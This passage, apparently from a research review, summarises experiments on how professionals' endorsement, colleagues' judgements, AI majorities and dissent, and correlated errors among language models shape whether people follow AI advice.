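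In Duan and colleagues' account, the teammate who spreads an opinion can be an AI, so one AI could vouch for another. If both use the same underlying model, the endorsement may be worth very little, because both could make the same mistakes.

Scripting the colleague's opinion would remove the problem of shared experience. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 participants played a resource allocation game with an AI and a human accomplice who was trained to express high, neutral or low trust. The study examined how contagion shows up in the words people borrow from one another. The same design could also test whether a colleague's expressed trust changes how often people follow the AI.

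### When a banker has the final say

Professionals can vouch for an AI's advice by putting their own name to it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in a field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. Such loans can pay well, but some borrowers default.

The researchers trained a neural network on records of about a million past loans, and it predicted defaults correctly 73 per cent of the time. Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers then assessed ten loans each, once on their own and once after seeing the AI's risk rating, and earned money for correct recommendations. Their final recommendations agreed with the AI's 70 per cent of the time and were not significantly more or less accurate.

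Research assistants then recruited customers at two branches in the autumn of 2021, and 130 of them gave usable answers. For each of ten loans, the customer had €100 to invest or keep, and decided once before seeing advice and once after. At least one participant in ten would receive the real outcome of one of their decisions. One group read that the advice came from an AI, and a second read that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group got the same advice as the second, but the researchers presented it as the banker's own without mentioning the AI.

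On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched that advice 79 per cent of the time when a banker was involved and 68 per cent when the AI advised alone. The table gives Yang and colleagues' estimates for all ten loans, adjusted for customers' first decisions and for differences in the advice. The last row comes from a later online experiment.

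| Comparison | Difference in how often final decisions matched the advice |
|---|---|
| Banker with AI, compared with AI alone | +15.5 points |
| The same, riskier loans only | +21.3 points |
| The same, less risky loans only | +9.4 points (not significant) |
| Banker with AI, compared with banker alone | −5.4 points (not significant) |
| Online: banker with AI, compared with AI alone | +7.1 points |

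Customers did not follow the advice more when they knew that the banker had used an AI. This suggests that the banker's presence mattered, rather than the combination of human and machine expertise. The comparison is slightly imperfect, because the researchers gave a figure for the AI's accuracy only to the customers who knew about the AI.

The evidence that a banker matters more for riskier loans is weaker than it looks, because an effect can be statistically significant for one set of loans and not for another even when its true size is the same in both. If the two estimates were independent, a 12-point gap between them would arise by chance about one time in six.

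Following the banker raised customers' payoffs in this case. Payoffs from their final decisions were about 45 per cent higher with the banker and the AI than with the AI alone, according to a model of the logarithm of the payoff. But the banker and the AI both gave good advice on seven of the ten loans and bad advice on three, so the gain depended on which loans the researchers had drawn. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust would harm customers if the advice were poor.

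To find out why customers followed the banker, the researchers repeated the experiment online with 87 people. This time both groups received identical advice and read that it was right in about 70 per cent of cases. People were still more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved. Participants had guessed beforehand that a banker working alone would be right less than 70 per cent of the time, and their expectations of the AI, with or without a banker, did not explain the difference. So they probably had some reason for following the banker other than expecting better predictions.

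Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to what they call emotional trust, which corresponds to affective trust. Among participants who had been unsure of their first decisions, the banker's involvement raised emotional trust, and those with more emotional trust followed the advice more often.

Emotional trust is only a tentative explanation for the banker's advantage. Taking it into account reduced that advantage only from 7.1 points to 5.9. The researchers tested five possible explanations on 87 people, and the rise in emotional trust among unsure participants would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for five tests. Participants also rated their trust after making their decisions, so they may have felt more trust in an adviser because they had just followed it.

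Another possible explanation is that people follow a banker partly to share responsibility for the decision and protect themselves from blame. The share of participants who felt they were not solely responsible was about 14 percentage points higher when a banker was involved, but the sample was so small that this difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

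### When a doctor stands behind medical advice

In two experiments with 2,280 people, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that a doctor's involvement did not improve people's opinion of an AI's medical advice (*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*). Participants read four short online exchanges, each a medical question and its answer, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited, but the researchers told some participants that the answers came from a physician, others that they came from an AI, and others that they came from both.

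In the first experiment, 1,050 people from about 60 countries rated answers labeled as a physician's more reliable than those labeled as an AI's, by 0.28 standard deviations, and more reliable than those labeled as joint, by 0.29. The gaps for empathy were almost the same size. Participants did not rate the joint answers higher than the AI's on either quality. They found the answers equally easy to understand under all three labels, so they were not marking down everything about the AI.

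The second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the British population, produced the same pattern. Reis and colleagues also asked how willing people were to follow the advice. People were at least 0.31 standard deviations less willing when an AI was involved, with or without a doctor. The researchers suggest that people may associate doctors with care and respect, find the use of AI dehumanising, or expect an AI to overlook their individual characteristics.

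Endorsing an AI can also lower people's opinion of the endorser. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic when the physician's description mentioned the use of AI. Their willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 points when the description did not mention AI, 3.32 when the physician used it for administrative work, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. A doctor's reputation may therefore increase trust in an AI less than one would expect, because people think less of a doctor who uses one.

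In one trial, reported in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review of 40 studies by Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), patients with prostate cancer trusted an AI more if a physician controlled it. Results are mixed in experiments that compare a doctor who uses AI with one who does not, according to Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*. Some experiments found similar acceptance of both, and others found that disclosing the use of AI reduced trust.

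### Why the banker helped and the doctor did not

The bank experiment's results may be consistent with the medical finding that AI involvement reduces trust in a professional's advice. Bank customers followed the banker's advice 5.4 percentage points less often when they knew about the AI. This difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error also includes a drop of nearly 13 points. The comparison included only 85 customers, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop like the one Reis and colleagues found.

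The experiments conflict on whether a professional's involvement makes people more receptive to an AI's advice, possibly because the bank measured decisions about money while the medical experiments mostly measured ratings. Earlier sections described several cases in which the two diverged. Reis and colleagues included one small measure of behaviour, which was whether participants saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those who believed that a doctor and an AI had written the answers, 22.9 per cent saved the link, compared with 18.5 per cent for the AI alone and 19.3 per cent for the doctor alone. The order fits the bank's result, but differences this small could be chance, and saving a link only shows interest in a service.

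A more promising explanation is that people care who is in charge. The bank's customers read about a banker who had worked with an AI, which makes the banker sound like the adviser and the AI like a tool. In the second medical experiment, participants read about an AI-supported chatbot whose answers a doctor reviewed and could revise, so the doctor seems to be only checking the chatbot's work.

In two experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues, members of the German public imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in the images of the retina. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before deciding. Among the 489 participants in the first experiment, trust in the decision averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Participants also thought the diagnosing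 AI took less account of them as individuals.

The second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. The diagnosing AI lowered trust only if the doctor viewed its suggestion and the images at the same time. If the doctor had formed an opinion first, participants trusted the decision about as much as when the AI had only highlighted features. In their written answers, people worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor. This worry is reasonable because physicians in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray study often followed incorrect advice.

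People in these experiments seem to have wanted a doctor who could catch the AI's mistakes, which is harder for a doctor who has already seen the AI's answer. If so, a professional's approval would be stronger evidence when it is independent. However, neither the AI's role nor the timing significantly changed how willing people were to follow the advice, so this explanation accounts for their trust better than for their willingness to act on it. Nobody has tested the explanation by giving bank customers a chatbot's advice that a banker had only revised.

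Personal stakes may also matter. The bank's customers were deciding about money they might really receive, and the banker's presence may have reassured them. Participants in the medical experiments were reading about a stranger's acid reflux, so they had no worries of their own for a doctor to calm. This fits the idea that affective trust drove the bank's result, but no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

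The personal nature of medical advice is a less convincing explanation. Qin and colleagues' framework predicts that people will prefer humans for tasks that call for individual treatment. But if people think an AI overlooks what is unique about them, adding a professional should help more in medicine than in banking, and it helped less.

Finally, the bank's AI was only moderately accurate, and customers knew this. Yang and colleagues suggest that a human's involvement may matter less when an AI is more accurate. The customers took part a year before ChatGPT appeared, so people who use capable chatbots every day might respond differently to the same labels.

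### When the AI gives the second opinion

An AI can also endorse a doctor. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which 135 American adults discussed daily stresses in an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex". The doctor was really a chatbot, because a team of human doctors could not have given so many people a consistent experience. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking therapy, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

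Participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible when CareBot agreed with it. When CareBot disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like. Disagreement created the most uncertainty among those who believed machines are more accurate and objective than people.

It is reasonable to feel less certain when two advisers disagree. Seeing the doctor as lazy is harder to justify, since arranging a second opinion takes extra work. Sundar, one of the researchers, recommends that doctors point out the disagreement and explain what might have caused it. For example, the AI's data may have come mostly from white Western patients, and the patient being treated is not one.

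If doctors are worse off whenever an AI contradicts them in front of a patient, they have a reason to avoid consulting it openly, or to do so only when they expect it to agree. Patients would then mostly hear the AI agree, and would learn little from it. CareBot's agreement was not evidence of anything either, because the researchers had decided in advance what it would say.

### What others think of people who follow an AI

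Colleagues can judge a doctor who uses AI as harshly as the public does. In 2024, Yang, Dai and colleagues asked 276 clinicians at the Johns Hopkins health system to judge a physician who recommended a new drug to a patient with diabetes (*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*). The patient and the recommendation were the same in every version, but the physician's use of generative AI varied.

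| Physician's use of AI | Clinical skill (out of 7) | Competence (out of 7) | Patient's experience of care (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To check a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main aid to a decision | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

The same clinicians rated generative AI as useful for making accurate assessments, and a version customised for their own institution as even more useful. So a physician could lose colleagues' respect by using a tool that those colleagues approve of. Yang, Dai and colleagues point out that such judgements can affect a career, because doctors refer patients to colleagues whose skill they respect.

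The penalty may not be specific to AI. In the version that did not mention AI, the physician decided alone, and no version had the physician ask a colleague or look something up. Earlier research found that people who ask for advice can seem less competent, so some of the penalty could be for needing help of any kind. The participants were also volunteers from a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to respond.

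In an experiment with 220 Americans, Almog (2025, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*) found that worry about such judgements can make people reject good advice. In each of 50 rounds, participants sorted a blurred picture into one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". They then saw a recommendation from an AI that they knew was right 85 per cent of the time, and could switch to it. They earned a $5 bonus if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct.

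Everybody had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won. Almog told half of them that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The caller would not praise or criticise them, and they would probably never meet the caller again.

Participants who expected the review switched in 72 per cent of the rounds where they disagreed with the AI, compared with 79 per cent for the others. Their final accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.2 per cent. They were also more likely to feel uncomfortable about the call (42 people, compared with 27) and less likely to agree strongly that they had made good use of the AI (38, compared with 55). Some of them apparently knew that they were giving up correct answers.

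In an exploratory analysis, the effect came almost entirely from participants who were not white. If it is real, this pattern would have serious consequences at work, but the finding is based on about 80 people and one of several group comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

Almog did not test what participants thought the caller would disapprove of. They may have feared looking lazy or wanted credit for their own answers. Either way, they assumed that following the AI would look worse than ignoring it, although nobody had said so. An employer who monitors AI use to encourage it might reduce it instead if staff make the same assumption.

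Knowing that colleagues use AI might weaken that assumption. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, tested this with a story about a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. The newcomer can ask a senior analyst or use an AI tool such as ChatGPT, and notices what others in the firm usually do. The client then complains that the report is poor. The 245 participants read which option the newcomer had chosen and rated how much they would regret that choice in the newcomer's place, from 1 to 5.

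The table shows average regret, combining the versions in which the newcomer had watched colleagues with those involving the boss instead.

| Newcomer's choice | Others usually ask an analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

Other people's use of AI reduced regret about using it by 0.42 points, but hardly increased regret about asking the analyst instead. Apparently, people feel comfortable having relied on an AI only if others do too, but can defend asking an experienced human whatever others do. Even where using AI was normal, people regretted it more than they regretted asking an analyst where that was unusual.

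The participants' written explanations suggest that blame is one reason. When the newcomer consulted the analyst in a firm where others used AI, some participants blamed the analyst for the poor report. An AI tool is harder to blame, so the person who chose it keeps more of the responsibility. Kornowicz and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people sometimes prefer human advisers because humans can take the blame.

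Whether the newcomer had watched the boss or colleagues made no significant difference to regret overall. Among participants whose newcomer had used AI in a firm where this was normal, regret averaged 4.01 after the boss's example and 3.82 after the colleagues' example. However, the boss in the story only used AI and never told the newcomer to do so. An instruction might reduce regret much more than an example.

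The experiment measured imagined regret after a failure and did not measure whether people would use or avoid an AI. But if people anticipate that regret, they have a reason to avoid AI until others have adopted it. Kornowicz and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which learning that others used an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was.

### Approval as evidence and as protection against blame

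We can expect people to respond differently to an endorsement depending on whether they treat it as evidence about the AI or as protection for themselves. If they treat a colleague's approval as evidence, they should care what the colleague knows about the AI, and the approval should influence them even when nobody will see what they decide. If they want protection, approval should matter most when others will judge the decision, and a powerful person's approval should count even if that person has never checked the AI's work.

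Erengin and colleagues found that people follow only teammates they consider trustworthy, which suggests that people are responding to evidence. The finding is not decisive, because a trustworthy colleague is also less likely to deny having recommended the AI if something goes wrong. The preference for doctors who form their own opinion first is a clearer sign that people respond to evidence, since independence makes a doctor's approval more informative and does little to change who is to blame.

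Almog's experiment is the best evidence that the audience matters separately from the AI's quality. Both groups knew that the AI was 85 per cent accurate and had the same reason to use it, and they differed only in the prospect of a review. The regret experiment also suggests that other people's use of a tool offers protection rather than evidence of its quality, because in every version participants gave their ratings after the report had failed. But some participants may have reasoned that a tool used by the whole firm had been a sensible choice, which would mean that they did treat other people's use of it as evidence.

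In real workplaces, endorsement of an AI usually comes with training in how to use it. Almog describes a study of child protection workers who decided which reports of possible harm to investigate. Their managers encouraged them to consult an AI tool in team meetings and trained them to recognize what they knew that the tool did not. Using the tool improved the results, unlike in many similar projects. Almog suggests that the managers' support may have removed the stigma of using the tool, but the training may also have taught the workers when to believe it.

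According to research that Almog cites, algorithmic recommendations may shield judges from blame when they make visible mistakes. A judge who follows the algorithm can point to it afterwards, but has to take responsibility alone after overruling it. This would encourage people to follow an AI, whereas the fear of looking lazy or unskilled discourages them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether observers see the AI as standard procedure or as a shortcut.

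The kind of approval affects whether people follow an AI when it is right. Approval from a colleague who has checked the forecasts helps people tell good ones from bad ones to some extent. If the publisher's managing director promised that nobody would get into trouble for using the AI agent, the marketing expert would be more willing to accept all its forecasts, including the wrong ones. In Almog's experiment, such a promise would probably have raised accuracy, because the AI was usually right and people were ignoring it out of embarrassment. At the publishing company, it would help only if the agent forecasts better than the team, and the director's promise is not evidence that it does.

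## How majorities and dissent affect whether people follow an AI

One colleague's approval of an AI is harder to use when another colleague disapproves, or when several AIs give conflicting advice. Suppose the publishing company buys two more forecasting programs. All three AIs favour the smaller city for the opening night. The editor favours the larger one, and the marketing expert's own notes on past events also support it. The smaller city has a three-to-two majority, but how much that should count depends on how accurate each source is and whether the three AIs made their forecasts independently.

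### Adding up evidence from humans and AIs

Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, measured how much weight people give each source in a group of humans and AIs. Sixty Americans recruited online imagined being assistant physicians deciding whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, another bowel disease. In each of 52 cases, they learned one symptom and saw diagnoses from one to three human or AI clinicians. They were told that the symptom and every clinician pointed to the right illness 66.7 per cent of the time, and that the clinicians had independent information. They then chose a diagnosis and stated how likely it was to be correct. They earned small bonuses for correct diagnoses and well-judged confidence.

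Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the right confidence for each case. Starting from even odds, a source that is right two thirds of the time doubles the odds of the illness it points to. If the symptom and a human clinician point to appendicitis and an AI points to diverticulitis, the odds of appendicitis are 2 × 2 ÷ 2, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67 per cent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so that each kind of source can have its own weight:

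log odds of appendicitis = bias + w(own) × E(own) + w(human) × E(human) + w(AI) × E(AI)

E is the evidence from each kind of source. Each source contributes ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), with a positive sign if it points to appendicitis and a negative sign if it points to diverticulitis. The bias is how far a person leans towards appendicitis regardless of the evidence. A weight of 1 means that people use a source as Bayes' rule prescribes. A lower weight means they rely on it too little, and a higher one too much. These weights differ from the weight of advice, where 1 means adopting the advice completely.

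Zhong and colleagues estimated the weights from participants' stated confidence. In a second study, 50 people judged 72 cases in which three advisers of one kind faced one adviser of the other kind. The advisers' accuracy varied, and a bar chart showed it in each case.

| Source | Study 1: all sources 66.7% accurate | Study 2: accuracy varied and shown |
|---|---|---|
| Own evidence (the symptom) | 1.41 | 0.72 |
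| Human advice | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| AI advice | 0.87 | 0.30 |

In both studies, people gave the most weight to the symptom. In the first study, they also gave significantly more weight to human advice than to AI advice, but in the second they did not.

In one case from the second study, three AIs, each 65 per cent accurate, diagnose diverticulitis, while one human clinician and the symptom, each 55 per cent accurate, point to appendicitis. Each AI gets a weight of ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.619, and the clinician and the symptom each get a weight of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.201.

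1. By Bayes' rule, the evidence for diverticulitis is 3 × 0.619 − 2 × 0.201 = 1.456, which makes it 81 per cent probable.
2. With the weights from the second study, the evidence shrinks to 0.30 × 1.857 − 0.30 × 0.201 − 0.72 × 0.201 = 0.352, a probability of 59 per cent.
3. People in that study also leaned towards appendicitis by 0.20. Subtracting this leaves 0.152, or 54 per cent.

A person with these average weights would still choose the AIs' diagnosis, but with little more confidence than in a coin toss.

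People in the second study made poor use of the evidence in general. They chose the likelier diagnosis 68 per cent of the time both when it was 56 per cent probable and when it was 99 per cent probable. In the first study, people chose it 90 per cent of the time when it was 89 per cent probable. The equal weights of 0.30 are less informative than they look, because people who make little use of any advice have little opportunity to favour advice from humans.

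Participants followed the majority of three about 75 per cent of the time when its members were individually more accurate than the lone dissenter, and about 32 per cent of the time when they were less accurate. Whether the majority was human or AI made no significant difference. Zhong and colleagues conclude that people consider both the size of a majority and its accuracy, and do not blindly follow either. But comparing individual accuracies can mislead, because three less accurate advisers who agree can outweigh a more accurate one. If three independent advisers are each right 65 per cent of the time, their agreement gives odds of about 6.4 to 1, while a single adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time gives odds of 4 to 1.

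The human advantage may have disappeared because participants saw each adviser's accuracy in every case. In the first study, they read it only once, at the start, and may have fallen back on their general beliefs about humans and AI. This would fit Vodrahalli and colleagues' finding that beliefs about AI mattered less or differently when the stated accuracy changed. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that keeping track of different accuracies was mentally tiring. They did not test either explanation, and participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

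### Why people gave humans more weight

Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight for humans in the first study as normative influence, because human and AI advice was equally accurate and a person who cared only about the evidence would have treated both alike. But participants may not have believed the stated accuracy. Someone who followed Bayes' rule perfectly, but thought the AI clinicians were right 64.6 per cent of the time instead of 66.7, would give their advice a weight of 0.87. Two percentage points of doubt are therefore enough to explain the whole gap. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that human advice may have seemed more valid.

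The symptom's weight of 1.41 is another reason for caution. That weight would be right for a symptom with an accuracy of about 73 per cent. A symptom cannot give approval, so people evidently give some sources too much weight for other reasons. The clinicians were also fictional, so participants had no real colleague to please.

Zhong and colleagues raise the possibility that people also thought of the AIs as a single adviser. When the evidence was evenly balanced, participants sided with the symptom 69 per cent of the time if one human supported it and two AIs opposed it, but 57 per cent of the time if one AI supported it and two humans opposed it. This would be expected if two AIs seemed to count for little more than one. But when only one human and one AI disagreed, participants still sided with the symptom more often if the human supported it (87 per cent) than if the AI did (81 per cent).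 That gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, seeing the AIs as one adviser cannot explain it.

The claim that humans and AIs have equal informational influence is also weak. Zhong and colleagues supported it with an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen limit. They set the limit at 0.85 standard deviations, twice the value they had first derived from research conventions, because their sample was too small to rule out smaller differences. Even with this generous limit, the results only just passed in both studies, so moderate differences between humans and AIs remain possible.

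A better way to detect normative influence is to compare what people say in front of others with what they write in private, as Asch did. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, did this with 165 people and 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group joined a video call with six actors posing as participants, who all gave the same unpopular answer on most dilemmas. Each real participant answered aloud after most of the actors and then filled in an individual form. Other participants heard the answers, with or without reasons, from a synthesised voice they believed was an AI.

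In the human group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 0.8 per cent for the AI that gave no reasons and 2.6 per cent for the AI that did. People seem to have often said things they did not believe in order to fit in with other people, but hardly ever to fit in with an AI. One participant explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." The comparison is uneven because participants faced six humans in one group but only one AI in the others. Six AIs might have produced more pressure, though probably not much if participants did not fear the AIs' disapproval.

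People may respond differently to an AI that has power over them. *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams*, a doctoral thesis (Zhong, 2024), includes two studies of authority. Giving a human or AI adviser formal authority did not significantly affect people's decisions, but letting the adviser decide whether to punish participants made their decisions worse. This effect was similar for human and AI advisers. AI colleagues may therefore have little normative influence mainly because they rarely have any say over people's pay or reputation. An AI agent could have more influence if an employer let it evaluate staff.

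### Panels of AI advisers

An AI majority can still influence people who do not care about its approval, because agreement among several AIs looks like strong evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 online workers. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see their partner again. They predicted alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each with a short explanation, and predicted again. Every AI was right in 35 of the 50 cases (70 per cent), compared with about 64 per cent for participants alone.

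Three AIs helped more than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on incomes was 73.7 per cent with three AIs and 70.6 per cent with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68 per cent compared with 64. The number of AIs did not significantly affect predictions about reoffending. Five AIs did not significantly beat one on any task, but with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. It also doesn't show that five AIs are worse than three.

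Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect than the panel's size. For panels of three, the table shows how often people made each kind of mistake when their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Over-reliance, AIs unanimous | Over-reliance, one AI dissented | Under-reliance, AIs unanimous | Under-reliance, one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 10% | 54% |
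| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 46% | 69% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 41% | 63% |

Here the majority's answer counts as the AI's advice. A single dissenting AI roughly halved over-reliance, but it also made people more likely to reject a correct majority. When people initially disagreed with the panel, their final accuracy was slightly higher if the panel was unanimous, though the difference was significant only for incomes. Dissent therefore makes people less likely to follow the majority, but it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

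The log-odds model gives a benchmark for judging whether people reacted too strongly to dissent. If AIs are independent and equally accurate in every case, opposing votes cancel out and only the majority's lead should matter, so a panel split three to two should count exactly as much as one AI. The next table shows how often people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Votes | Majority's lead | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
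|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3 to 2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 to 0 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4 to 1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

When the majority led by the same number of AIs, people switched less often if any AI dissented, and least often if two did. Their accuracy did not significantly improve after they saw a three-to-two split, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion. Caution could also explain it. The AIs were equally accurate overall but not in each case, so a split suggests that the case is hard and that the majority may be less reliable than usual. People who ignored a narrow majority may have been reasoning sensibly. The rows for different panel sizes come from different participants, so small differences between them mean little.

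Tsuchiya and Baba describe the effect of unanimity as conformity pressure, but participants reported feeling little pressure. Asked whether the AI felt pushy or put pressure on them, they gave average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the ratings did not rise clearly with the number of AIs. Several said they treated repeated agreement as a sign of correctness, while a few said they felt they had to go along with the majority. In a further test, giving the three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. Most of the influence therefore seems to have been informational.

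### When agreement among AIs is weak evidence

An AI majority is better evidence when its members make different mistakes. If three independent AIs are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of them will be right 78 per cent of the time, and with five this rises to 84 per cent. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were simple programs called decision trees, all taken from one larger model trained on the same 500 cases. The researchers chose trees whose predictions varied, but the trees probably still shared some mistakes, so a fourth and fifth may have added less information than independent advisers would have. This could help explain why people did not detectably benefit from the larger panels.

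Disagreement is normal even among very good advisers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, start from an eighteenth-century result that the majority of a group of independent advisers, each better than chance, becomes more reliable as the group grows. They calculate how often a user would see a split, meaning at least two advisers on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, but the user sees a split about 61 per cent of the time. A user who takes every split as a warning would often doubt a majority that is almost always right.

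The size of a majority still affects how likely it is to be right. In another of Sasahara and colleagues' examples, 14 advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 93.8 per cent chance of being right. If the vote is eight to six, the chance falls to 84.5 per cent, so some loss of trust after a narrow vote is justified.

When advisers share their mistakes, they disagree less often and their agreement means less. Statisticians can express this as the number of independent advisers that a panel is worth:

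effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of advisers and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is equivalent to n independent advisers when r is 0, but to only one when r is 1, however large n is.

Real AI models tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, those three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, even though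 they came from three different companies.

Shared errors can make a majority worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but that answer often lost the vote.

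*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. These models make fewer mistakes, so their agreement may still be more reliable than that of weaker models, but asking a second accurate model is less likely to reveal the mistakes they do make. Models also become less independent if they see one another's answers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models moved towards a consensus that experimenters had invented. The effect grew as the number of supposed participants rose to five, and changed little after that.

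In Zhong and colleagues' example, advice from three independent AIs put the probability of diverticulitis at 81 per cent. If the three always gave the same answer, they would count as one adviser, and the probability would be only 55 per cent. Someone who suspected this would be right to give the AI majority less weight. But such suspicion is unlikely to be the main reason people gave AI advice little weight in the second study, because they gave human advice equally little.

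People often fail to make this adjustment. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups treated correlated signals as if they were independent, an error called correlation neglect. The error can also occur with a single AI if it bases its advice on information the person already has. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical analysis, shows that a person who makes this error counts the same evidence twice. The more they trust a weak AI of this kind, the worse their decisions become. As one remedy, the paper suggests training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

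At the publishing company, three forecasting programs that all use the same national sales database could agree on the smaller city because of one error in it. The marketing expert could learn more by asking what data each program used than by adding a fourth program.

### When other people disagree with the AI

A human colleague might provide the independence that a second AI lacks. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested whether second opinions help people judge an AI's advice. Participants decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. In the first of three experiments, with 428 people, some also saw another online worker's judgement, which matched the AI's about 77, 51 or 30 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

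People who saw second opinions relied on the AI less, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Even in the group where the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Accuracy did not change significantly, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller rise in under-reliance applied to more reviews.

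If the two effects stayed the same size regardless of the AI's accuracy, second opinions would improve decisions only when the AI was right less than about 66 per cent of the time. This is a rough estimate, because people would probably react differently to a better or worse AI. But it supports Lu and colleagues' suggestion that routine second opinions are more likely to do harm as AI becomes more accurate.

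When a peer's second opinion matched the AI's answer, people were no more likely to follow the AI than people who saw no second opinion, and when the AI was wrong, they were less likely to follow it. This may be because participants had seen peers contradict the AI on other reviews and had come to trust it less in general. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the overall level of agreement to estimate how good the AI was, without thinking much harder about each review.

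In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues presented the same second opinions as coming from either another worker or another AI, and found no significant difference in how people used them. People seem to have reacted to the disagreement itself rather than to its source. But the experiment kept the cases of disagreement the same, and a real second AI might disagree in different cases than a person would.

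In the third experiment, which had 336 participants, people in two of the three groups could click a button to request a peer's opinion. Having this option still raised under-reliance and did not significantly reduce over-reliance, and most people never used it. In theory, letting people decide when to ask for a second opinion could reduce over-reliance without raising under-reliance.

Lu and colleagues compared 31 people who asked for a second opinion at least once, and whose peers usually agreed with the AI, with similar people who had no access to second opinions. Over-reliance was 47 per cent among those who asked and 61 per cent in the comparison group, with no significant increase in under-reliance. Accuracy was 73 and 69 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Under-reliance rose among people whose peers usually disagreed with the AI, even if they had chosen to ask.

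This result is promising, but it is weak evidence that choosing when to ask solves the problem. The analysis was exploratory, and people who ask for another opinion may already be more sceptical than people of the same age and education who do not. Participants were also not much better than chance at choosing when to ask. Those with mostly agreeing peers asked for an opinion on 51 per cent of the reviews where the AI was wrong and 47 per cent of those where it was right.

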